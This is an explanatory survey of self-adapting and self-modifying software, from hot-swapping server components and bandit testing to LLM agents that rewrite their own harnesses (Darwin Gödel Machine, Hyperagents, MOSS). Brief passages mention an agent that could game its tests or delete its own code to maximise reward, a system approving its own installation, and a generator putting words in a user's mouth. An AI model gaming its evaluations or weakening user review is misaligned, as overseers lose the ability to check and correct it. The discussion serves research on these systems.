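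Which server is fastest depends on what people request. When they repeatedly requested the same large text files, the best plain server took 11.9 milliseconds per request and the best one with caching and compression took 0.7. When they requested a variety of small images, the plain server took 1.3 milliseconds and the best one with a cache took 2.9, because searching the cache took longer than reading the disk.

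Trying these versions on live traffic requires hot swaps, which replace code while the program runs, because repeated restarts would interrupt users. In *Self-Designing Software* (2025), Porter, Rainford and Rodrigues Filho explain why hot swaps are risky in mainstream languages. Engineers test versions A and B separately, each from start to finish. Swapping mid-run gives B the data that A left behind, which can put the program in a state that neither version would have reached alone and that no test has covered. Suppose that A records the last piece of a file it has sent, while B records the next piece to send. Each works on its own, but if B takes over when the record reads 7, it sends piece 7 again and corrupts the download.

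The group created a programming language, Dana, to make such mixtures hard to produce. Every Dana component has an interface, which lists the functions that other components can call. The interface also declares which data passes from an old version to a new one, such as the position reached in an open file. To replace a component that holds such data, Dana:

1. briefly stops the program from creating or destroying objects that use the component;
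2. connects the program to the new version, so that new objects will use it, and lets the program create objects again;
3. takes each existing object in turn, holds back new calls to it and waits for calls in progress to finish;
4. gives the declared data to the new version, releases the waiting calls and deletes the old version.

On a fully loaded server, the pauses for individual objects averaged 29 millionths of a second, and the longest was under half a millisecond. Switching from one complete configuration to another took 1.4 seconds on average, but the server kept working for nearly all of that time. Dana's declarations fix the type of each piece of data, but programmers still have to give the data the same meaning in every version. The 2016 experiments also assumed that all 42 combinations were valid.

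### Learning about parts instead of whole servers

Testing each of the 42 servers for ten seconds would take seven minutes, and one test each might not be enough. Porter and colleagues reduced the work with regression, a statistical method that here estimates how much each component contributes to speed:

score = baseline + effect of request handling + effect of file handling + effect of compressor + effect of cache type

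The score is one divided by the average response time, so higher is better. Measuring every component against a default version leaves only 11 numbers to estimate. A ten-second trial of one cache improves the estimate for every server that uses that cache. The system then applies Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible value for each of the 11 numbers, uses those values to calculate a total score for each of the 42 servers, and runs the server with the highest total.

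The saving depends on each component having much the same effect in every combination, the same assumption that weakens the Taguchi method. Porter and colleagues partly avoided the problem by assigning a separate effect to the component that both caches and compresses.

When simulated users repeatedly requested small text files, the system found a very good server in about 50 seconds. With large files it took about 200 seconds, after the researchers adjusted its starting assumptions to suit the slower responses. Real traffic recorded from a NASA website was much harder, because the mix of requests kept changing and the system could seldom compare two servers under the same conditions. On that traffic, the system took about 400 seconds to improve, only slightly less than it would have needed to try every server once.

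In another test the researchers alternated between two kinds of traffic every 100 seconds. The system made no clear progress until they gave it two categories, one for how varied the requests were and one for how much of the content was text. It could then store separate estimates for each kind of traffic and reuse them when that kind returned. The researchers had defined both categories by hand from their knowledge of web servers.

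### Making new components from recorded calls

Until then, people had written every component. The group next had the software make its own, which makes it self-modifying under the strict definition. A probe records each call to a component in the running program, including the inputs and the result. A genetic improvement search like Janus Manager's then looks for a better version of the component away from the live system, scoring each candidate by replaying the recorded calls. The new component joins the pool, and the live system learns when, if ever, to use it.

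One target was the hash function, which decides where a table stores each item. A good function spreads items evenly for the data that users supply. A function that always returned zero would put every item in one place, which would slow the table down, but the table would still find them all. The search can therefore make drastic changes without breaking the program. The same is true of the rule that decides what a cache discards. A sorting routine, however, may return the wrong order if one line is wrong. Porter and colleagues expect that evolving one sorting method into another would be far harder, since most of the programs in between would not work. They suggest that language models may come to do this work instead.

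They list four unsolved problems. Learning algorithms need settings that suit the conditions, but they are used because nobody knows the conditions beforehand. People still design the categories of traffic by hand for each kind of program. The number of combinations grows so fast that users may put up with a slow program for a long time while the system searches. Useful new components are hard to produce, either by hand or automatically.

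### What limits a live trial

Traffic is the main constraint for websites. Miikkulainen and colleagues give 2 to 4 per cent as a typical conversion rate. An A/B test needs about 81,000 visitors per page for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 2 to 2.2 per cent. A shop with 500 visitors a day would need almost eleven months, by which time its products and customers might have changed. A bandit algorithm would show the weaker page to fewer people, but each visit would still show only whether one person bought something. A busy web server gets a response time from every request, so it can collect useful data in ten seconds.

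More data doesn't help if conditions differ between trials, as they did with the NASA traffic. The software can also change those conditions itself. In *Losing Control*, a companion paper to *REX*, Porter and Rodrigues Filho point out that a faster component lets the server handle more requests, which changes the traffic the system is using to compare components.

With enough parts, there are also too many combinations to test with any amount of traffic. A program with 20 interchangeable parts and three versions of each has about 3.5 billion combinations, and testing each one for ten seconds would take 1,100 years. Regression would need to estimate only 41 numbers, but it would miss combinations that work unexpectedly well together. Evolutionary search can find some of those, but it needs many more visits.

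People still have to set the objective for the search. Porter and Rodrigues Filho explicitly leave defining the goal outside their system, and Ascend's customers decide what counts as a conversion. For a server, as for a JIT compiler, the choice is fairly safe, because a poor version only makes users wait. But versions of a web page can differ in what they let people do. If the freight company's objective were completed bookings per visitor, a bandit algorithm would probably favour the form without the dangerous-goods field, and do so more efficiently than an A/B test.

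### Language models that write the variants

Earlier bandit systems for advertising chose from a fixed set of advertisements, as *TextBO* (2025) notes, but language models can keep adding to the set. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model at Meta that rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers used Meta's existing records of advertisements that differed only in wording to train a scoring model to predict which wording would attract more clicks. They then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well.

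For ten weeks in 2024, Meta gave about 35,000 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated selected advertisements. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use, and Meta's delivery system favoured the versions that performed best. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher click rate. If the models were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Purchases would have been a better objective, but were too rare and noisy to train on.

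A model that can write good variants may still be unable to predict which will do best. *LOLA* (2024) tested language models on headlines from the website Upworthy and found that even the better methods were only slightly more accurate than guessing. In simulations with Upworthy's data, combining the best method's predictions with a bandit algorithm earned more clicks than an A/B test or a bandit algorithm alone.

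Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) built a system at Meta with a similar division of labour, which they describe in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*. A language model writes five versions of a person's text, and a model trained on past A/B tests ranks them. The language model receives the ranking and writes five more, and the ranking model picks the best of the ten. After many such runs, people review the picks, and Thompson sampling chooses among the approved texts on live traffic.

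In the main trial, 40 texts by the model competed with 10 by people. The best of the model's texts got 45.1 per cent more engagement, such as clicks, than the best human one, and two further trials gave leads of 46.7 and 36.2 per cent. The model's texts also took the top six places, but with four times as many entries they would do so about one time in four even if both groups were equally good. The size of the lead is more persuasive, although the best of 40 has an advantage over the best of 10.

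The text that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd out of 50 in the live trial, so using it untested would have been a mistake. But the model's top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human-written one. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model is useful for deciding what to test, and that evaluation has replaced writing as the bottleneck. Advertisements are an easy case, since a poor one usually wastes only the space it occupies. A checkout page written by a model would have to pass tests showing that it charges customers the right amount before it could be tried on them.

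## 2023–2026: AI agents that rewrite their own tools and source code

In a live trial, some users have to use a bad version of a program before anyone finds out it is bad. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that would avoid this risk by rewriting itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite would help. Nobody has built a practical version. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to build agents that edit their own tools and source code. These agents test their changes instead of proving that they will help, though several are named after Schmidhuber's proposal.

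### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs one program that works on its task alongside another that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true about the machine's hardware, initial code, surroundings and goal. Schmidhuber expresses the goal as a utility, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

The search generates candidate rewrites, each paired with a candidate proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds a valid proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would let the search continue and perhaps find a better rewrite, so a valid proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile.

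Some of these proofs should be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes a moment to install, the machine can prove that the change is worth making without calculating its exact utility.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine has to skip some good rewrites because it cannot prove they are improvements. Time is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial search tests small programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets one part in 10²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the search could take about 10²³ steps, or roughly three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster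 one, but only after proving that the replacement is better.

A proof also guarantees only that the rewrite serves the stated goal. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Why later systems test their changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. They give the example of adding a tool that runs tests, which seems useful but may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. Proving the benefit would require axioms describing how a language model reacts to a new tool, and nobody knows how to write them.

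A test avoids this problem by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and counting successes. But the result applies directly only to those tasks, and it partly depends on luck. If an agent solves half of 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 tasks, it is about 7.

Most research agents of this type edit themselves to score higher on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program can mark automatically, and not in response to users' behaviour. A few instead use records of conversations with their users. The benchmark experiments came first and give the best evidence of how much an agent can improve by editing itself.

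### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open files, overwrite them and run commands. They then had it improve its own Python code, including the instructions it gives its language model. In each round, the system:

1. tests the current agent on the benchmarks and stores the results in an archive with its code;
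2. picks the best agent so far;
3. has that agent study the archive, choose one improvement and write it, which can take about an hour;
4. makes the result the current agent.

A second language model checks every 30 seconds whether the working agent is stuck or has strayed from its task, and can stop it.

"Best" means the highest utility, which Robeyns and colleagues define for each problem as

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

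The formula treats any cost above $10 as $10, and the system halves the utility if the agent runs out of time. An agent that solves a problem for $5 in 150 seconds gets 0.75. An agent that gives up immediately without spending anything gets 0.5, the same as one that solves the problem but uses nearly all the money and time. The averages reported for the first agent imply a utility of roughly 0.59, only slightly better than it would have scored by giving up immediately.

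The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. On 50 of these problems, the agent's success rate rose from 17 to 53 per cent over 14 rounds. The rise was uneven, with a fall from 44 per cent in round 12 to 27 per cent in round 13, and some of this variation is probably chance. The 53 per cent may also be partly luck, because it is the best of 16 results on problems that were also used in selecting the agents.

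The changes make some improvement plausible. The first agent had to rewrite a whole file to alter one line, so it soon wrote itself tools that changed only the relevant part. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. The 15 rounds cost about $7,000 in language model fees.

Editing the harness helped much less when the model could already do the work. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, the agent mostly passed each question to OpenAI's o3-mini. On its own, o3-mini scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two tests, while the whole agent averaged 76. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning aids the agent had added to its harness interrupted the model's own reasoning.

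### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every agent that can still edit code, and any of them may become a parent. Always building on the best agent so far can stall progress, because some useful changes lower the score until a later change builds on them. The system is more likely to choose agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.

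The system saves money by testing in stages. Each new agent tries 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code try 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that solves more than 40 per cent of its tasks and ranks in the top two gets more tasks, for a total of 200.

After the system had created 80 new agents, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored worse than their parents. Two simplified versions of the system performed worse. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon slowed. The other kept only the latest working agent, so one bad edit held back the agents that came after it.

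In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the system's best agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks used in the search. It solved only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. The full-benchmark result is the better measure of the improvement.

Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The agent learnt to view part of a file and replace a particular piece of text. It also began attempting a task several times and using a language model to choose between the attempts. These changes helped other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the original harness solved 19 per cent of 200 tasks and the evolved harness solved 59.5 per cent.

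One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cost around $22,000. The system was not fully self-modifying, because the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive.

### Tools written for one task

Live-SWE-agent creates its own tools while it works on a problem, without the long search. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that lets a model only run commands. Its instructions encourage the model to write tools as scripts, and after every step the harness prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help.

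One such script edits files and prints a warning when it can't find the text it should replace. The standard command, sed, reports success even if it has changed nothing, so an agent can mistake a failed edit for a fix. Another script displays library records stored in a specialised format that is hard to read with ordinary commands. The agent discards its scripts after each task, so its adaptations don't carry over to the next.

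On all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent solved more than the plain harness with every model tested:

| Model | Plain harness | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The best result, 77.4 per cent, represents 16 more problems solved than the plain harness managed with the same model, Gemini 3 Pro. The real gap may be smaller. The testing company Vals AI measured 76.4 per cent with the same model and plain harness, which would leave a difference of five problems.

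Repeating the question seems to help. On 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62 per cent without making tools, 64 per cent when only the opening instructions mentioned them, and 76 per cent when the harness also prompted the model about them after each step. Weak models can't use the method well. On the same problems, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 44 to 14 per cent because it misinterpreted the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop.

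Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with earlier self-improving agents on 60 problems. It solved 39, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 30. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, as guiding its search by how productive whole family lines of agents are. Live-SWE-agent needed no preparation, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine took 1,231 hours to prepare and the Huxley-Gödel Machine took 512.

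### Editing the part that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses programming skill both to solve its tasks and to edit itself, so getting better at one should help with the other. Getting better at writing poetry, by contrast, wouldn't help an agent edit its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore put two agents in one program. A task agent solves the tasks, and a meta agent edits the program, including its own code. A hyperagent can therefore rewrite its procedure for deciding what to improve next, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure written by its designers.

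The researchers ran the system five times for each experiment. The figures below are medians on final tests, with robot scores on a separate scale:

| Task | First agent | Best evolved agent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% | Original Darwin Gödel Machine: 30.7% |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71.0% | An existing reviewing agent: 63.0% |
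| Writing the reward formula that trains a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | A standard formula: 0.348 |
| Grading olympiad mathematics solutions | 0% | 61.0% | An existing grader: 67.0% |

The starting scores of zero make the progress look greater than it was. The first agent failed because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so its score doesn't show how well the model could judge a paper or a proof, and some of the gain came from learning the format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the new tasks scored 59.0 per cent on papers and 0.348 on the robot task. Hyperagents did better on both, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the practical gain was that nobody had to customise them for the tasks.

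In some runs, the hyperagent added a memory for lessons and code to track its scores over time. One entry in the memory recorded that an earlier version had rejected too many papers, and that the next version had overcorrected and accepted 94 per cent of them.

To test whether such additions were useful elsewhere, the researchers took meta agents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots and had them build a mathematics grader. After 50 rounds the median score was 62 per cent, while the original meta agent still scored 0. But after 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61 per cent and those with earlier experience reached 64, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier experience clearly saved time, but it may not have raised the agents' final scores.

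The rules for choosing parents and measuring success stayed fixed in the main experiments. This limits what a hyperagent can improve, but also prevents it from raising its score by rewriting the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agents could still game the training tasks, and that the results don't show self-improvement speeding up without limit.

### How the scores compare with current models

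New models have since beaten all the programming scores. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 per cent on 1 September 2026, using the plain mini-SWE-agent harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4 per cent at about 10 cents a problem. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because little room for improvement remains.

Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8 per cent in 2025 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* lists 80.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's own harness. The best result on the test maker's standard harness was 59.1 per cent in June 2026, but it came from a different model, so the gap between these two scores doesn't measure the value of the harness. On Polyglot, LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Leaderboard* lists 88.0 per cent for GPT-5, now an older model itself. GPT-5 could make a second attempt after seeing test errors, while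 the Darwin Gödel Machine had only one attempt.

| Agent | Benchmark | Score | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | SWE-bench Verified, 50 problems | 53% | 97.0% on all 500 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 problems | 50% | 97.0% on all 500 |
| Live-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 77.4% | 97.0% |
| Live-SWE-agent | SWE-Bench Pro | 45.8% | 80.3% |
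| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 30.7% | 88.0% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 26.7% | 88.0% |

Better models have therefore added more than self-editing did, at least on these tests. Someone who spent $22,000 evolving a harness in 2025 could have scored far higher the following year by keeping the 100-line harness and changing the model. Harnesses can still matter on longer or less familiar work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 when the research group upgraded its harness, test environments and limits on text length, but it changed all three together, so the harness's effect can't be isolated. With one model at 97 per cent, the benchmark has only 15 unsolved problems left on which a better harness could raise the score.

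Work on self-editing agents continued in 2026. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators along with its agents. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* seeks to remove the evaluation step. *Ouroboros* presents a coding agent that develops itself, with a review of changes to its core.

### Agents that save skills

Agents that serve real users usually change themselves more modestly, by writing skill files. The idea goes back to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft. When Voyager worked out how to do something, such as making a tool, it saved the working program and could reuse it in later, harder tasks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that systems like Voyager did not rewrite the mechanism by which they improved.

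Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, applies the idea to everyday work. It creates skills after complex tasks, revises them as it uses them and decides what to keep in its memory. For example, if it books freight and the user has to remind it about the identification number for lithium batteries, it could save a note to ask for that number whenever a shipment contains batteries. Users often give the reason when they correct an agent, so it can learn rules like this one that the freight company's click log could not have supplied.

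A companion project tries out new versions of Hermes Agent's skills and instructions. It accepts a version only if the full test suite passes and the text stays within a size limit, which is 15 kilobytes for a skill. SkillClaw (2026) works on a shared collection of skills, so that what one agent learns can help others. Sharing can also spread a malicious skill file to many agents.

Cai and colleagues argue that written skills become less reliable over weeks of use, as notes accumulate and each one gets less of the model's attention. Notes also can't fix some faults. For example, if the harness delivers a message to the wrong conversation, the model that should have answered never receives it.

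### MOSS: from a failed conversation to new code

MOSS, released in May 2026, lets an agent's harness change in response to failures in its users' conversations. It was built for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people message through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and other services. OpenClaw's harness is much larger than those in the benchmark experiments. It routes messages between these services and the agent, runs plug-ins, and stores conversations, memories and passwords.

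MOSS collects evidence in two ways. A scheduled job reads what has been added to the user's conversations since its last run and splits it into chunks. A language model evaluates how well the agent handled each chunk, and MOSS saves the ones handled poorly. Users can also complain in the conversation, which prompts the agent to start a scan of that session. MOSS groups the saved chunks into a batch for each conversation and by default closes the batch when it has eight chunks.

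The scan can find only failures that are visible in the text. If the agent booked the batteries without their identification number and the customer thanked it, the conversation might look like a success.

Once someone starts the process, MOSS scores the original conversations to set a baseline. For each task it chooses four to seven points that a good answer should cover, and rates each as strong, adequate, weak or missing. These points stay the same for the rest of the process, so later versions face the same standard. MOSS then works through seven stages:

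1. **Locate.** A coding agent reads the failed conversations and diagnoses the fault, without proposing a fix.
2. **Plan.** It identifies the underlying cause and specifies which files to change and what to leave alone.
3. **Plan review.** A separate step approves the plan or sends it back as misdirected or too narrow.
4. **Implement.** The coding agent writes the change.
5. **Code review.** Another step compares the change with the plan. If it rejects the code, MOSS restores the earlier files before the next attempt.
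6. **Task evaluation.** MOSS rates the new version's answers on the points chosen at the start.
7. **Verdict.** MOSS decides whether it has fixed the batch, should try again, or has reached a limit of the language model or the harness.

An outside program such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex does the reading and writing. MOSS controls the order of the stages, and that control code doesn't change. Dividing the work also lets a reviewer reject a bad plan before any code is written.

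Between code review and task evaluation, MOSS builds the new version and starts several temporary copies in containers, sealed-off environments with their own files. The copies retry each failed task several times, because a language model may succeed once by luck. Replaying the tasks can expose faults that a reviewer would miss, such as two parts of the harness acting in the wrong order. The copies can't access the user's live data, which protects the data but prevents this step from revealing faults that depend on it.

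If several rounds bring no improvement, MOSS stops and treats the best version so far as finished. The version it offers to the user may therefore be only a partial fix.

The agent then tells the user that a new version is ready and waits for permission to install it. Users can ask to see the plan, the code changes and the scores. This gives them more control than Office 2000's menus did. But most people can't judge a change to a message router, and the explanation comes from the agent that MOSS would replace.

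After the user agrees, a supervising program outside the container restarts OpenClaw with the new code. For up to 90 seconds, it checks every 5 seconds that the container is running, that it has sent a sign of life within the past 30 seconds, and that two status commands succeed. If three checks in a row pass, the supervisor confirms the new version. Otherwise, it rolls back the change.

The supervisor has to run outside the container because a program can't restart itself after it has stopped. Conversations and memories are stored separately and survive both updates and rollbacks. The health check detects a version that won't run, but it doesn't assess the quality of the answers. A version that starts normally but gives worse advice would pass, possibly in under 15 seconds, and remain until a user or a later scan detected the problem.

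### The experiment on four tasks

Cai and colleagues tested MOSS on OpenClaw with the language model DeepSeek V3.2. They used four tasks from a public benchmark, made up of two assignments, each in Chinese and English. In one, the agent had to find urgent support tickets that had missed their deadlines. In the other, it had to follow failed jobs and broken connections through several services to find out why shops weren't receiving new stock.

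OpenClaw at first gave partial answers. MOSS found that the agent was combining several lookups into one command instead of using the tools designed for them. The results came back merged, and the harness had no code to help the agent separate them. MOSS added a hint that appears when a result covers several items, and a rule that blocks the combined command so that the agent has to make separate requests. The change added 177 lines and removed one across three files, including one with new tests.

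The benchmark's own grader, which MOSS did not use to make its decisions, scored the answers from 0 to 1, with 0.75 as a pass:

| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 | +0.21 |
| Missed deadlines, English | 0.25 | 0.55 | +0.29 |
| Missing stock, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 | +0.24 |
| Missing stock, English | 0.21 | 0.90 | +0.70 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |

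All four scores rose after one round while the model stayed the same, so the new code very probably helped on these tasks. The size of the effect is much less certain, because each score is the average of only three attempts and one task contributed almost half of the total gain. The score on the Chinese version of that task rose only a third as much. OpenClaw passed one of the four tasks on average.

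MOSS read the failed attempts at the four tasks, wrote a change to address them, and was then tested on the same tasks. That may be enough for a user who wants one particular failure fixed, but the experiment doesn't show whether the change helps with other jobs that require several lookups, or whether the new rule gets in the way when a combined command would be the right choice. A fairer test would add similar tasks that MOSS hadn't seen, along with ordinary tasks that OpenClaw already did well.

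The experiment also made little use of two features meant for real users. The failures came from a benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scan picks out bad conversations. The researchers had the system approve its own installation, so they didn't test whether users would understand the proposed change or refuse it.

### Does the agent need new code or better instructions?

Cai and colleagues argue more broadly for changing code. A programming language can express anything a skill file can, because code can always insert the same text. Code can also do things text can't, such as reroute a message, and it takes effect every time, even when the model would have missed a written instruction.

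This argument is convincing for faults in routing, stored data or the order of operations. The experiment supports it less strongly, because half of the fix was a hint, text that the model has to read and follow. Only the rule that blocks the combined command works regardless of what the model does. A skill file telling the agent to look up one item at a time might have produced much of the same gain, but the researchers didn't compare the two.

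The Live-SWE-agent results suggest that code and instructions work well together. On 50 problems, mentioning tools at the start raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points, while having the harness repeat the suggestion after every step added another 12 points. The suggestion is an instruction, but delivering it at the right moment required code. MOSS's hint is similar in that it appears only when the agent has received a confusing result.

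Cai and colleagues expect faults that text changes can't fix to become more common as harnesses grow, but they don't count how many of OpenClaw's failures are of this kind. They also call MOSS the only system in their comparison whose changes reach the harness. But in their notes, they describe Hermes Agent's companion project as evolving code as well as skills and instructions, so the difference may be smaller than they suggest.

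Changing code also has drawbacks that a skill file avoids. Anyone can read a note about lithium batteries, check it and easily delete it. A faulty harness can affect every conversation, including those unrelated to the original complaint. And once MOSS has altered one person's copy of OpenClaw, someone has to reconcile that copy with the public version whenever OpenClaw's developers release an update. If a sentence can fix the fault, it is better to try a skill file first.

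## 2025–2026: Applications that write features for one user

MOSS rewrites the harness of one person's assistant after something goes wrong. A similar method lets people add a missing feature to an ordinary application by asking for it. Vendors turn down most such requests because a feature that few people want rarely justifies a programmer's time. If a language model can write the feature in minutes, the application can add it for one person without changing anyone else's version.

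Two research systems from 2026, SelfEvolve and ReqEvolve, write features for individual users. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* gives the example of a Netflix customer who asks what people in the same city are watching. Netflix has no such function, so the program would write one, test it, install it and answer the question.

### From a request to a working function

Fahim and Ferrari follow the request "I want to discover people to connect with" through ReqEvolve, in a social network program that already stores profiles and connections:

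1. A language model compares the request with descriptions of the program's existing functions. If one fits, the program simply runs it. If none does, the model picks out the parts of the code and data that a new function will probably need, because the whole project may be too long for it to read.
2. A rule-based checker looks for missing details. It expects the form that many development teams use, "As a [role], I want [something], so that [benefit]", and finds that this request lacks a role and a benefit.
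3. The model fills the gaps by guessing. It asks itself who will use the feature and answers "Social network user", then asks what the benefit is and answers "Expand my social network".
4. It turns the completed request into conditions that a program can test. Someone with connections should get a list of suggested profiles, and someone without any should get an empty list.
5. It writes tests for these conditions, then the function. In the example, the first attempt suggests random people and fails. The second suggests friends of friends and passes.
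6. It reads the finished function and writes further tests for unusual cases, such as a contact whose profile is incomplete.
7. The program saves the function with a description of when to use it. The function is available at once, without a restart.

SelfEvolve, the earlier system, has only the first step and the last three. It turns a request into a function name and a short specification without checking for gaps. Both systems stop after six failed attempts.

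ReqEvolve guesses instead of asking because its designers think people find it easier to comment on a working prototype than to answer questions. The example shows how a guess can become a requirement. The message that rejects the random suggestions attributes the words "close connections (friends of friends)" to the user, who never said them. A new member with no connections gets an empty list, although new members probably need suggestions most. The function still passes its tests because they contain the same assumption.

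In ReqEvolve, the person who requests a new function can use it immediately and ask for changes. Before other users get it, developers are supposed to inspect a log of the guesses, the code, the tests and the reasons for each rejection. ReqEvolve is therefore self-modifying in the strict sense only for the person who made the request.

### What the experiments measured

The SelfEvolve researchers ran 11 tasks five times each, and the new function passed their handwritten tests in 51 of 55 runs. One task, suggesting friends from the records of 100 users, succeeded all five times. When the researchers removed the stage that writes and checks tests first, successes fell to 40 and the average number of attempts rose from 2.2 to 4.7. The best of three general coding systems succeeded in 17 runs, but those systems help developers write code before release and had no built-in way to install it in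 a running program.

The requests in that experiment were also fairly technical. Fahim and Ferrari quote one that specified the function to create, the data file to read and a setting to follow. For ReqEvolve they wrote 72 requests in the style of ordinary users, four for each of 18 Python projects, and deliberately put defects in about 30 per cent of them. They ran each request four times on three systems: the full ReqEvolve; SpecFix, a tool that repairs ambiguous programming instructions; and ReqEvolve without its interpreting steps, which is equivalent to SelfEvolve.

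| Type of task | ReqEvolve | SpecFix | Without interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a function into existing code | 93.8% | 80.5% | 55.5% |
| Build on functions generated earlier | 75.0% | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Process data | 90.2% | 72.3% | 54.5% |
| All tasks | 89.2% | 70.5% | 56.6% |

On the friend-suggesting project, ReqEvolve succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, SpecFix in 13, and the version without interpretation in 5. Fahim and Ferrari concede that the comparison with SpecFix is not entirely fair, because SpecFix mostly handles technical instructions.

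Because a request to "discover people" has many acceptable answers, the researchers had another language model read the code and answer two to four yes-or-no questions about it. One "no" counted as failure. A researcher checked 267 of these verdicts and agreed with 83 per cent. The 17 per cent disagreement rate is higher than ReqEvolve's 10.8 per cent failure rate, so its success rate of 89.2 per cent is less precise than it looks. Judging errors are unlikely to explain its 33-point lead over the version without interpretation, since agreement was similar for all three systems.

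ReqEvolve did slightly better on the defective requests (93.2 per cent) than on the well-formed ones (87.5 per cent). Most of the defective requests left something out, so more answers counted as correct. A real user with a particular idea in mind might have rejected many of those answers.

The researchers attributed 20 of the 31 failed runs to the model writing wrong code despite having the right requirements and files. In five others it had the wrong files or lacked a necessary one, and in the remaining six the judge had marked working code as broken. Fourteen of the 31 functions ignored code they should have used, either the project's own classes or functions that ReqEvolve had generated earlier. This weakness is worrying in a program that grows by request, because each new feature adds code that later ones have to work with.

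The conditions were also much easier than those in a commercial application. The researchers made up the projects, the largest of which had about 3,100 lines, and no real users wrote the requests or tried the results. GPT-4.1 wrote both the code and the tests, so it could repeat a mistake in both. Using separate instructions for each job reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. GPT-4.1 was already old by 2026, so a current model might write better code. Neither experiment checked whether a new function had broken an existing one.

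### Interfaces made for a single question

In November 2025, the Gemini app and the AI Mode of Google Search began answering some questions with a complete interactive page, coded for that one request (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025, *Generative UI*). In Google's example, someone researching mortgages gets a calculator for comparing two loans. The program that wrote the calculator stays the same, and Google doesn't add the new code to its own products, so this is not self-modification in the strict sense.

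The model works from long instructions. In an early prototype, they ran to about 3,000 words and told the model to build something interactive even when a sentence would do. For example, a user who asked for the time was supposed to get a working clock. After the model writes a page, small programs correct common faults in it before the user sees it.

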